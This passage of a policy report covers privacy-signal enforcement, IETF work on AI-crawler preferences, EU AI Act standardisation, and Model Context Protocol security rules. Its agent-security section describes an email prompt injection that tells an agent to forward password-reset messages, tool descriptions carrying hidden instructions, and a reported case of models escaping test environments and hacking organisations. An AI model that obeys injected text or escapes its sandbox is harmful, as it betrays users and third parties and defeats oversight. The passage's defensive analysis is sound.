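| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | Kept selling the data of visitors who sent it |
| July 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million | Kept passing data to advertisers after users opted out, including by signal |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million | Did not honour it |
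| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Applied it only to the device that sent it, even when the user had logged in |

Most of these cases involved other violations too, so they do not show how large the penalty would be for ignoring the signal alone. The sums are also small for companies of this size. The penalties probably mainly affect other firms' lawyers, who now have to treat the signal as a compliance matter. Writing for Reuters, George and Dargan (2026), two lawyers who advise businesses, describe joint sweeps by several states. Khoshbakht, in *Global Privacy Control and Hybrid Consent Modes*, counts 12 states that require businesses to recognise such signals, and adds that since January 2026 California businesses have had to show visitors that they honoured the signal.

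When Consumer Reports tested 40 online retailers in 2025, about 30% appeared to ignore opt-out requests. GPC also does not stop all tracking. Researchers measured cookies that a user accepts on one site and that trackers then read on other sites before the user consents there. Switching on GPC cut the number of these cookies by 30% on average, according to a summary in W3C's *WG New Spec*, the request for a technical review of GPC.

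Defaults caused less trouble for Global Privacy Control (GPC) than for Do Not Track because regulators wrote rules for them. Colorado does not accept a signal that is on by default in an ordinary browser, but it accepts one from a product that people choose for its privacy features. Brave, a privacy-focused browser, sends GPC by default.

California also enacted a law in October 2025 that requires browser makers to include, from January 2027, an opt-out signal that users can easily find and switch on. The governor had vetoed a broader version in 2024 that also covered mobile operating systems. In January 2026, *Intent to Prototype* (Czarnecki, 2026) proposed adding GPC to Chromium, the open-source code on which Chrome and Edge run.

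GPC is still a draft standard. The W3C published another working draft on 11 June 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and its architecture reviewers were only starting to look at the design that August. Companies nevertheless pay penalties for disregarding GPC, while hardly anyone obeyed Do Not Track, which reached a more advanced stage at the W3C.

This comparison is the best evidence that the lack of a legal duty mattered most, but other differences could also explain the outcome. GPC requests less than Do Not Track did, and it arrived when advertisers had already lost much of their access to cookies in Safari and Firefox. The European Commission is interested in using GPC under its proposed changes to data protection law, according to the same review request. If European law gives the signal a different meaning from California's, the W3C group may have to address some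 questions it has so far left to legislators.

### AI preferences

The IETF is now working on a similar signal for publishers. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to stay out of. The file sets rules by crawler and by page, and it provides no standard way to let a company fetch a page for its search engine but not use it to train an AI model.

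The IETF chartered its AI Preferences group, AIPREF, in January 2025 and gave it until August to finish two documents, one defining the categories of use and one explaining how to attach a preference to a page. The group nearly had a text by June, but when the chairs asked for final objections in September, several participants opposed the whole approach. As the chairs explained in IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the critics argued that AI is a technique and not a purpose. On this view, forbidding "AI use" is like forbidding a particular programming language, and search engines use AI throughout.

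Publishers were worried specifically about AI systems that fetch an article and summarise it to answer a reader's question without ever training on it, because the reader may never visit the site. The group tried to cover this with a category called at different times AI inference, AI use and AI output. Open Future (2026), the organisation of one of the two editors, records that the positions on a broad category "proved to be irreconcilable". By March 2026 the group had removed many of the contentious terms, and the chairs were aiming for what the minutes call a "Minimum Viable Product" (IETF, 2026).

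The August draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) kept two categories. "AI Model Training" covers changing the learned parameters of a model that generates content. "Search" covers applications whose main purpose is to send people to the original page. These applications must link to the page and may show excerpts, but not summaries. A publisher who allows search also allows the search company to train models on the page, but only for use in that search service.

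Even these definitions carried a note that they did not have consensus. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reported that, after another meeting and more changes, the group was close to agreement on training and had mostly agreed, provisionally, on search. Cooper, who heads a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, said AI use was still contentious. The original deadline had passed more than a year earlier, and the August 2026 date that replaced it had also passed.

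The four largest AI and search companies then moved ahead of the group. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared training opt-out, and an Anthropic engineer submitted its specification to the IETF. A site adds ordinary robots.txt rules for a made-up crawler named `__usage_ai-training`, and participating companies read them as a preference about training. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* uses the group's definition of training, but it is an individual submission with no formal standing. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to start early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date.

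The announcement helps publishers, who no longer need a separate rule for every company. The companies conceded less than it might seem. OpenAI already let sites block its training crawler, and its *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the new step as a "voluntary effort". The four companies have made existing opt-outs easier to use, which is close to codifying what they already did. They did not offer a shared preference on search or AI answers, where publishers and AI companies disagree most.

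Cooper points out that the companies' signal may become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides. That would weaken the publishers' position in the group. Unlike the DAA, the companies have not walked out, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have taken an active part in the group's work. But if most sites adopt their signal, the companies will have little reason to accept a broader one.

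AIPREF resembles Do Not Track in other ways. Keller and Thomson's draft leaves recipients free to decide whether to follow a preference, and the group does not check compliance or verify which crawler is visiting (Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). A voluntary promise can also lapse, as Yahoo's and Twitter's did. Participants have begun to raise competition law, and on 25 November the chairs ruled sustained argument about it out of scope (Nottingham (2026), in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*). The IETF chairs' view of their group is similar to the DAA's complaint that the W3C was not a place to settle public policy, although part of the publishers' case is that they cannot afford to refuse Google.

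Law gives AIPREF a better chance than Do Not Track had. European copyright law lets publishers use machine-readable notices to opt their works out of text and data mining for most commercial purposes. Cooper reports that most of the largest American and European AI companies have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to follow such preferences. A company that ignores a training preference in Europe therefore risks legal action as well as bad publicity. However, the AIPREF group is stuck on the use of pages to answer questions, which no comparable rule clearly covers.

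The group will probably publish a preference about training and may well publish one about search. It is unlikely to publish one about AI answers unless a regulator or a court first makes the companies expect something worse.

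## European product law: device passwords and the AI Act standards

EU product law usually sets a general requirement and leaves the detail to a standards committee, whereas California's legislature decided what a browser's opt-out signal meant before any standards body had finished defining it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires some systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", which a committee must then define. The European Commission decides whether the committee's standard is good enough to have legal effect. It accepted a standard for connected devices only in part, because the standard let users go without a password. Most of the AI Act's requirements still have no finished standard.

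### From a legal duty to a cited standard

The Commission sends CEN, CENELEC or ETSI a standardisation request, which names the legal provisions that need standards and sets a deadline. A technical committee then drafts the text. Bisconti and Galisai explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) that "shall" marks a requirement in a standard, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An annex matches the standard's clauses to articles of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match.

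Once the national standards bodies have approved the text, the Commission can cite it in the Official Journal, cite it with restrictions or leave it out. Citation gives the standard legal effect by creating a presumption of conformity. A company may use another method but has to defend it point by point.

Unlike FERC, which can send back a weak grid standard but can't write a better one, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, which have much the same legal effect as a harmonised standard. Article 41 of the AI Act allows this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver a text that falls short of the request or neglects fundamental rights. The Commission must also not expect to be able to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. A provider (the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market) that departs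 from common specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

The Commission has used such powers mainly for medical products, and its rules there can be exact. Under its 2022 specifications for diagnostic tests, a standard laboratory screening test for HIV must give a negative result for at least 99.5% of uninfected blood donors.

### A standard that let users skip the password

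In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 common factory usernames and passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood other people's servers with traffic, and many owners never noticed.

The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 lets the Commission require chosen types of device to avoid harming networks, protect personal data and guard against fraud. In 2022 the Commission set 1 August 2024 as the date from which most internet-connected radio devices would have to meet these requirements. It moved the date to 1 August 2025 because CEN and CENELEC needed more time to write the standards.

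The resulting standard, EN 18031, has one part for each duty. Clause 6.2.5.1 covers factory passwords, which must be strong and different on every device unless the user has to change them at first use. Clause 6.2.5.2 covers all other passwords. A manufacturer could satisfy both clauses and still let the user go without a password. For example, if a security camera's setup screen offered a "skip" button and the user pressed it, anyone who reached the camera over the network could watch the video.

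On 28 January 2025 the Commission cited all three parts in Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138, but with restrictions. If a manufacturer applies the two password clauses in a way that lets users go without a password, the standard gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission also withheld the presumption where the access controls on toys and childcare devices don't ensure parental control. For devices that handle money, it judged that none of the standard's methods for checking software updates was sufficient on its own.

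The decision still allowed a skip button. A manufacturer that applies a cited standard in full can assess its own product and sign the declaration of conformity, but one whose device falls under a restriction must take it to a notified body. This is an organisation that a national government has authorised to check products against EU law. A camera maker could therefore make every user set a password, or keep the skip button and pay for the outside check. With only six months left before the duties applied, most makers had good reason to change the setup screen.

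The case for the opt-out is weak when the duty is to protect networks, because the victims of a hijacked camera include strangers who never agreed to the risk. The arguments for it are that owners can judge their own risks and that a forgotten password is a nuisance on something like a humidity sensor. Committee members circulate drafts and comments among themselves, so outsiders can't easily tell who wanted the opt-out or whether anyone opposed it.

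ETSI had already written a standard for consumer devices, EN 303 645, first published in 2020. Where a device uses passwords, the standard requires them to be unique to that device or chosen by the user, which rules out the shared factory passwords that Mirai exploited. A separate provision requires some form of authentication before anyone can change security settings over a network. Britain made the ban on shared default passwords compulsory in April 2024. The Commission did not cite EN 303 645 under the directive, which covers more than consumer products. It had asked CEN and CENELEC for new standards.

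The Cyber Resilience Act will apply security requirements to almost all products with digital elements from December 2027. The first supporting standard is dated 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers it.

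### The AI committee misses its deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In May 2023 the Commission asked the committee for standards in ten areas to support the AI Act, whose main duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems used for sensitive tasks such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit.

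The committee missed its first deadline, April 2025. The Commission updated the request that June and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed, as European Parliament Research records in *AI Act*. Part of the delay arose because the Commission sent its request more than a year before the Act was published, so the committee started drafting while legislators were still changing the law. JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which follows the committee's work. That decision gave the Europeans more control over the content but left them more text to write.

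In autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to finish their AI standards faster. On 30 September their Technical Board, which oversees all their standards work, postponed any new AI project that the Commission had not requested, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports. In October the board allowed AI drafts to skip the formal vote if national bodies had approved them in the earlier enquiry vote. A small group of experts already on the committee would finish the most delayed drafts.

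Normally, a national body can vote yes at the enquiry, attach objections and check whether the committee has dealt with them before voting again. Under the faster procedure there would be no second vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would address the comments in the next version, which it would start preparing right after publication. A member with a serious objection would therefore have to vote against the whole draft or accept a text that might become law in practice before anyone fixed it. CEN-CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary.

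ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that the Commission's assessors would check every requested standard earlier, before the enquiry, and that the committee would have strict time limits for resolving comments.

The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, went to a formal vote anyway. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, almost three and a half years after the original request.

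By late October, EN 18286 was still the only AI Act standard in the Official Journal. A July list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité includes drafts on risk management (prEN 18228), cybersecurity (prEN 18282) and other subjects. One of the drafts, prEN 18229, has several parts covering subjects such as logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO and IEC published an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, and certifiers can audit companies against it. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard was not fully aligned with the final text of the Act. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard instead.

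ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act differ mainly in whose risk a company has to manage. Under ISO/IEC 42001, which follows the same template as the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation sets its own objectives for AI, assesses the risks against them, and chooses controls from a list, explaining any it leaves out. The AI Act is concerned with harm to the people a system affects. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes this point and calls for standards that deal with risks to individuals and with particular AI systems, not only with how an organisation runs itself.

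Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software slightly favours men. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company might record a small risk to its reputation, accept that risk and still pass an audit. Under the AI Act, it has to consider the risk to the women whom the software ranks too low, whether or not any customer complains.

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a documented quality management system. CMS, a law firm, says the draft turns that article into controls for governance, documentation and evidence that companies can carry out and auditors can check. The ranking company would need a written procedure for testing its software before release, a named person responsible for it, and records that the tests took place. An auditor could confirm all three even if the tests were poor.

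The standard therefore sets process requirements, as Article 17 does. The Act originally let only the smallest companies meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, but a 2026 amendment extended this option to all small and medium-sized companies.

### Who decides how accurate is accurate enough

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The Act does not set these thresholds itself, and the draft standards are unlikely to set them either.

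Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, use an app for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, to show how much depends on this choice. An app that is 99.8% accurate could be worthless. Suppose that 200 people out of 100,000 have melanoma. A program that tells everybody they are healthy is right 99.8% of the time and finds no cancers. A second program finds 160 of the 200 cancers and wrongly alarms 1% of the healthy people, or 998 of them. The second program is more useful, but its accuracy is only 98.96%.

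A provider therefore has to choose which measure to use, how to balance missed cancers against false alarms, which people to test the app on, and what score is good enough. The choice of people matters because an app tested mostly on pale skin may fail on dark skin. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that each choice involves a judgement about which errors matter more, so none can be purely technical. They expect the accuracy standard to tell providers how to select, measure and document their metrics, but to leave these judgements to the providers.

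Robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when conditions change, has the same gap. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out that robustness can be tested only after the tester specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable, and against what. A filter that keeps harmful videos away from children should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through. A system that spots shoplifters might be tuned to catch nearly all of them but raise more false alerts, or to raise fewer false alerts but miss more shoplifters, depending on how its owner wants to treat innocent customers. The planned standards that Tamponi and colleagues reviewed did not yet give providers enough detail to make such choices.

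Bias is harder still, because some reasonable definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, a problem Meding (2025) notes in *It's complicated*. Suppose 500 of 1,000 loan applicants in one group would default, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A lender's model flags 80% of the future defaulters in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group would default. The model treats the groups equally on both measures, but it wrongly flags 20% of the people who would repay in the first group and 5% in the second.

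In the first group, though, the model flags 500 people, of whom 100 would have repaid, or 20% of the group's 500 reliable applicants. In the second group it flags 200 people, of whom 40 would have repaid, or 5% of the 800 reliable applicants. A reliable applicant in the first group is therefore four times as likely to be turned down. As long as the default rates differ and the model makes mistakes, a lender can't equalise all three measures. Meding warns that companies can pick whichever measure makes their system look fair. A standard could prevent that by requiring one measure, but the people writing it would have to decide which kind of unfairness is worse.

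The Act does fix a few limits itself. The table sets them beside the matters that it leaves open.

| Subject | What the Act fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Providers keep them for at least six months | Whether the purpose calls for longer |
| Remote biometric identification | Two competent people must confirm a match, with some exceptions | How similar two faces must be before the system reports a match |
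| Risk management | The remaining risk must be acceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
| Accuracy | The level must be appropriate, and users must be told what it is | Which measure to use and what score is enough |
| Robustness | The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults | Which disturbances to test and how much loss of performance to tolerate |

These gaps are harder for the Commission to close than the one in EN 18031. There, it could identify two password clauses that an unsafe product could satisfy and withhold the presumption of conformity from such products. An accuracy standard with no minimum score has no equivalent clause to restrict. The Commission can refuse to cite the standard, or cite it for only part of Article 15, but it can't easily use a restriction to add a minimum score that the committee never wrote. For that, it would have to request another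 standard or adopt common specifications.

### Who sits on the committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and about 9% represented civil society. CEN and CENELEC have no equivalent of ANSI's one-third limit and rely instead on the rule that only national bodies vote.

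That safeguard is weaker at the drafting stage, when experts argue over the wording before national bodies vote. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) say in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that large multinationals, which can best afford the experts, do most of the drafting. Borrowing from ISO/IEC standards can further dilute the influence of small firms, academics and campaign groups, because experts from around the world write those standards. JTC 21's decision to develop two key standards without ISO/IEC may therefore have helped European groups with few resources.

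Consumer groups have had some influence. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, as a contributor to EN 18286 from the beginning. But a count of participants doesn't show who won a particular argument, and outsiders have trouble checking even that count. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, someone asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups. That request led to a complaint, and the Ombudsman reported the result in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November.

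The finished standards can also be hard to obtain, because CEN, CENELEC and ISO/IEC charge for them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, which form part of EU law. ISO and IEC responded with a court challenge. They argue that sales fund the committees' work, and that with free access they would have to find the money elsewhere.

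### Is industry making the value judgements?

Critics object that the EU has handed decisions about fundamental rights to unelected committees dominated by companies. Lewis and colleagues discuss this worry, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that industry's role in standards and providers' discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents.

The drafts support part of this criticism. The committee is not expected to set an accuracy threshold at all, so there is little sign that it has set a low one to suit its least willing members. In practice, each provider decides how many missed cancers or unfair refusals are acceptable in its own product. For many systems, nobody outside the company will check that decision before the product goes on sale, since most providers of high-risk systems that are not part of regulated products may assess themselves. Market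 surveillance authorities can demand the documents later. Leaving the decision to providers is arguably worse for the public than a lenient threshold in a standard, which campaigners could at least read and challenge.

Defenders reply that there is nothing agreed to write down. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different answers to the same question, that providers often don't control all their training data, and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. A standard can require a test only if different laboratories get similar results from it, and for many AI systems they don't yet. A general standard also has to cover every sector, and an error rate that is tolerable in software that moderates online comments would be unacceptable in software that helps a doctor.

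This is a good argument against a single threshold for all high-risk AI, but a much weaker one against separate thresholds for separate uses. Bisconti and Galisai themselves propose general standards that specify methods and sector standards that set thresholds. A medical standard could require a system to find a minimum share of cancers at a stated rate of disease. Tamponi and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement. The HIV test specifications show that European regulators can set such thresholds when a test has one clear purpose and laboratories agree on how to measure its performance. But laboratories have reference samples for HIV, and there is no equivalent for deciding which job applicants deserved an interview.

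Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing systems. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone was developing them. UL's woodstove committee left out creosote partly because no one would pay for a test, and AI standards may face a similar problem. JTC 21 is preparing technical reports on accuracy in computer vision and language tasks, which is a start, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that such documents will settle which errors are acceptable.

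### How late standards moved the law

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. Without standards, each provider would have had to devise its own proof of compliance, and authorities in 27 countries might have judged the results differently. Companies on the committee had a reason to finish the standards, because without them they risked fines under a vague law.

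In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing that fallback so that the duties would start only once it had confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or on a final date at the latest. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, delayed the start by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and by 12 months to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its recitals attribute the delays to the late standards, along with missing common specifications and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

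If the duties had taken effect only once the standards were ready, any company that disliked the duties would have gained from every month of disagreement. Fixed dates remove most of that incentive. But the EU has now postponed duties twice because of late standards, for connected devices and for AI, and companies may expect it to do so again. There is no evidence on record that anyone deliberately slowed the AI drafts, and much of the delay could be due to the changing law and the very broad request for standards.

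The postponement will also have effects after the new dates. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start may go on selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A recruitment program that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, while a rival released a month later would have to comply from the start. AI companies tend to update their products often, so the exemption may end sooner than it would for a machine.

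In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, and allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European bodies. A credible threat of common specifications could push a committee towards a stricter text, as long as the Commission has the experts to write them. The Commission has had grounds to consider them for AI since the first deadline passed in April 2025.

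Standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are further behind. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It instead points providers to a code of practice, which helps them show how they comply but gives no presumption of conformity. This gap affects AI agents, which companies usually build on such models. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. JTC 21's standards would therefore apply to an agent that shortlists job applicants, but generally not to one that reads a user's email and books their travel.

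## Agent security standards now being written

Several other groups are writing security rules for the agents that the EU's AI standards will mostly leave out. None of them is law as of December 2026. The most detailed are a protocol controlled by engineers at a few AI and cloud companies and a set of practices issued by three US government agencies.

### How an agent goes wrong

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward all password reset messages to a stranger. The language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which instructions it should follow. If the agent obeys the email, the attacker has hijacked it by prompt injection. Training and filters make this less likely, but no known defence stops every attempt.

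The attacker can act through the agent, which already has access to the user's account, without stealing a password. Checking who is connecting to the mail server doesn't help, because the right agent is connecting with the right credentials. Limiting what the agent can do helps, as does having a person approve risky actions.

Agents can also cause harm without being attacked. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

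### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that lets AI applications use outside services such as calendars, databases and payment systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Each service runs an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools with descriptions. The model reads the list and picks a tool, and a client inside the application sends the request. The server's answer goes back into the text that the model reads. An attacker can hide instructions in the descriptions or the answers.

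The specification follows an IETF convention in which MUST marks an absolute requirement, while a developer may depart from a SHOULD for a good reason after weighing the consequences. The current rules, dated 28 July 2026, are mainly in *Tools* (2026) and *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

| Subject | MUST | SHOULD |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | Some servers that stand in front of another company's service get the user's consent for each new client | Applications let a person refuse any tool call, show which tools the model can use, and ask before sensitive operations |
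| Untrusted content | Servers check what they receive and clean up what they send. Clients distrust a tool's labels for its own behaviour unless they trust the server | Clients check a tool's results before the model reads them |
| Access | Servers control access and limit how often clients call tools. They accept only tokens issued for them and never pass a client's token on | Login services issue tokens that expire quickly |
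| Records | | Clients log tool use for later audits |

Under the Model Context Protocol, an application that lets its agent call any tool without asking the user goes against a stated principle but breaks no binding rule. The protocol's overview, in the version that applied until July, contained the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", where hosts are the AI applications. The overview also specified that words like "must" are binding only in capitals, and this "must" is in lower case. A draft from two weeks before the July revision kept the lower-case wording.

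The maintainers had some reasons to choose SHOULD over MUST. An agent that files reports overnight has nobody to ask. People who see fifty requests a day soon approve them without reading, so a MUST could add little protection. The protocol also can't detect a violation, because a tool request contains the tool's name and inputs but doesn't record whether a person agreed. But a laboratory could still detect one by installing the application, asking it to delete a file and checking whether it asks for approval first.

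A narrower MUST that required approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, would avoid most of the burden. The maintainers would have to define those actions, and the specification already uses the term "sensitive operations" without defining it.

### Tokens

The rules on access tokens are much firmer. A token is a string that proves an agent may act for a user. If one token worked everywhere, an attacker running a weather server could take the token an agent sent it and use it to read the user's appointments on a calendar server. Clients must name the server for which they want a token, and each server must reject tokens issued for any other. A server that needs another company's service must get a separate token for it.

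The only firm rule on user consent guards against a related attack on servers that connect to another company's service under a single fixed identity. Once a user has approved that identity, an attacker could connect a new client and inherit the approval, so these servers must ask the user to approve each client that registers with them.

These token rules apply only to products that support the protocol's authorisation system, which was still marked OPTIONAL in the May 2026 draft of the current revision. WorkOS, which sells login software, explained in September that servers reached over the web SHOULD follow it. A server must have "proper access controls" whatever method it uses, but the specification does not define "proper".

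None of this stops the malicious email. The mail server would receive a valid token from the right client and return the message as asked. The server must "sanitize" its output, which for ordinary software means removing hidden code, but the attack here is a plain English sentence. An attacker who runs a server will ignore the rules. The user then depends on the client to check what comes back, which the specification recommends (SHOULD) but does not require.

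### Five revisions

The maintainers have published five versions of the specification in under 21 months. The rule on approving tool calls has developed very differently from the rules on authorisation.

| Revision | Approval of tool calls | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A person SHOULD always be able to refuse | No rules |
| March 2025 | Unchanged | Optional system for web connections |
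| June 2025 | Unchanged | Clients must request tokens tied to one server |
| November 2025 | Unchanged | Applications can ask the user for extra permissions as the need arises |
| July 2026 | Unchanged | Clients must not reuse credentials with a different login service |

The sentence on approval in *Tools* (2024) is unchanged in the current version, and so is the list of security steps for clients, apart from one technical addition about data formats. Between the two versions, agents went from novelties to products that can work unattended for hours.

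The Model Context Protocol went from having no token rule to making it a MUST within eight months. The June 2025 list of changes says the rule is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The maintainers took the solution from RFC 8707, an IETF standard published in 2020, so an open committee had already argued over the details. Developers can easily check compliance by sending a server a token meant for another one. The rule also requires no action from users, whereas approval interrupts them.

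Among other changes, the July 2026 revision tightened how clients register with login services. Under the earlier method, a client unknown to a login service could register itself on the spot. In February, David Nalley of Amazon Web Services (AWS) had described this as a security problem in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026), because nobody vets the client first. The revision steers developers towards a method in which the client publishes a description of itself at a web address and the login service reads it. The old method still works for login services that lack the new one. Under a new policy, the maintainers must wait at least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it.

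Another change shows how a requirement can depend on a recommendation. An attacker who controls one login service can sometimes trick a client into handing over a code issued by another. To prevent this, *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to check that the login service named in each response is the one they expected. But it says only that login services SHOULD include their names, and without a name the client has nothing to check.

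### What security researchers dispute

Most of the detailed criticism comes from security firms that sell products to address the problems they describe, but their technical points are specific enough for other engineers to check.

Akamai, a network security company, says the July revision removed some risks. Earlier versions gave each connection a session number, and anybody who obtained the number could impersonate the client. The new version has no such sessions, but Akamai points out that developers now have to set some security boundaries themselves. A shopping service, for example, may give the agent a basket number to quote in each request. The specification advises servers to check that the caller is entitled to use that number, but the maintainers marked the section containing this advice as non-binding.

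Mindgard (2026) found a similar gap in Tasks, the feature for long-running jobs. The July revision moved Tasks from the core protocol to an optional extension and dropped a binding rule on access control. Without that rule, a carelessly built server might let anyone who knows a job's number read its results. Mindgard advises developers to check every request against the logged-in user, and to return the same error for another person's job as for a job that doesn't exist. The omission may well have been an editing slip, but a developer can now follow the text exactly without meeting the old requirement.

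Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* raises a more fundamental objection. The credential belongs to the application, so two hundred agents run by one application all share an identity. After an incident, investigators can find out which application misused a token but not which agent did, or for whom. Permissions also cover types of access rather than particular actions. Tigera wants rules that could let a finance team's reporting agent read a ledger but never transfer money.

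The MCP specification has listed things that servers MUST do since its first version, so *MCP Security Considerations* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, goes too far in claiming that the protocol includes no normative (binding) security requirements. The complaint is easier to understand because several of those duties are vague. Syed wrote the draft without a working group's backing and also developed the scanner it describes. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one was due to expire on 3 December.

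These disputes are mostly between security firms and the protocol's maintainers. Consumer and privacy groups, which argued over Do Not Track for years, have been much less visible. Yet the people who could lose most include some who don't use agents, such as someone whose private messages are in the inbox of a user whose agent is hijacked.

### Who decides what the protocol requires

Model Context Protocol's governance rules give seats to individuals, not companies. Anyone may submit proposals, and a group of core maintainers meets every two weeks to vote on them. Two of them are lead maintainers, who can veto any decision and appoint or remove the other core maintainers. The original governance proposal listed preventing capture by a single organisation as one reason for individual seats.

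Both lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol work for Anthropic. Den Delimarsky, whom Model Context Protocol (2026) credited with co-writing the authorisation rules, joined David Soria Parra in the role in April 2026. The six other core maintainers include Paul Carleton of Anthropic, Clare Liguori of AWS and Nick Cooper of OpenAI, so AI and cloud companies employ at least five of the eight people who vote. For safety standards, ANSI usually limits any one interest category to a third of the committee's seats, and a committee like this could hardly meet that limit.

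Only a lead maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules. The change then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation entity that holds the project. The lead maintainers will therefore keep their veto for as long as they want it.

Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed eight companies in its top membership tier: Anthropic, Block, OpenAI, AWS, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. Each has a seat on the technical committee, which reviews new projects but does not write the protocol. The foundation had 146 members by February 2026, and members of every tier can join its working groups, including one on security and privacy. Nalley, who chairs the foundation's board, presents this arrangement as a vendor-neutral home for the industry's shared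 technology. The arrangement makes it harder for one company to take the protocol private, but it does not give users a vote on the security rules.

Under federal Circular A-119, a consensus standards body should be open, balance interests, follow due process, hear appeals and decide by consensus. The protocol's development is fairly open, since proposals and the notes on them should be public. But it doesn't require a balance of interests, and there is nobody to hear an appeal against a lead maintainer. Agencies may still use the protocol, because the circular favors consensus standards but doesn't ban others.

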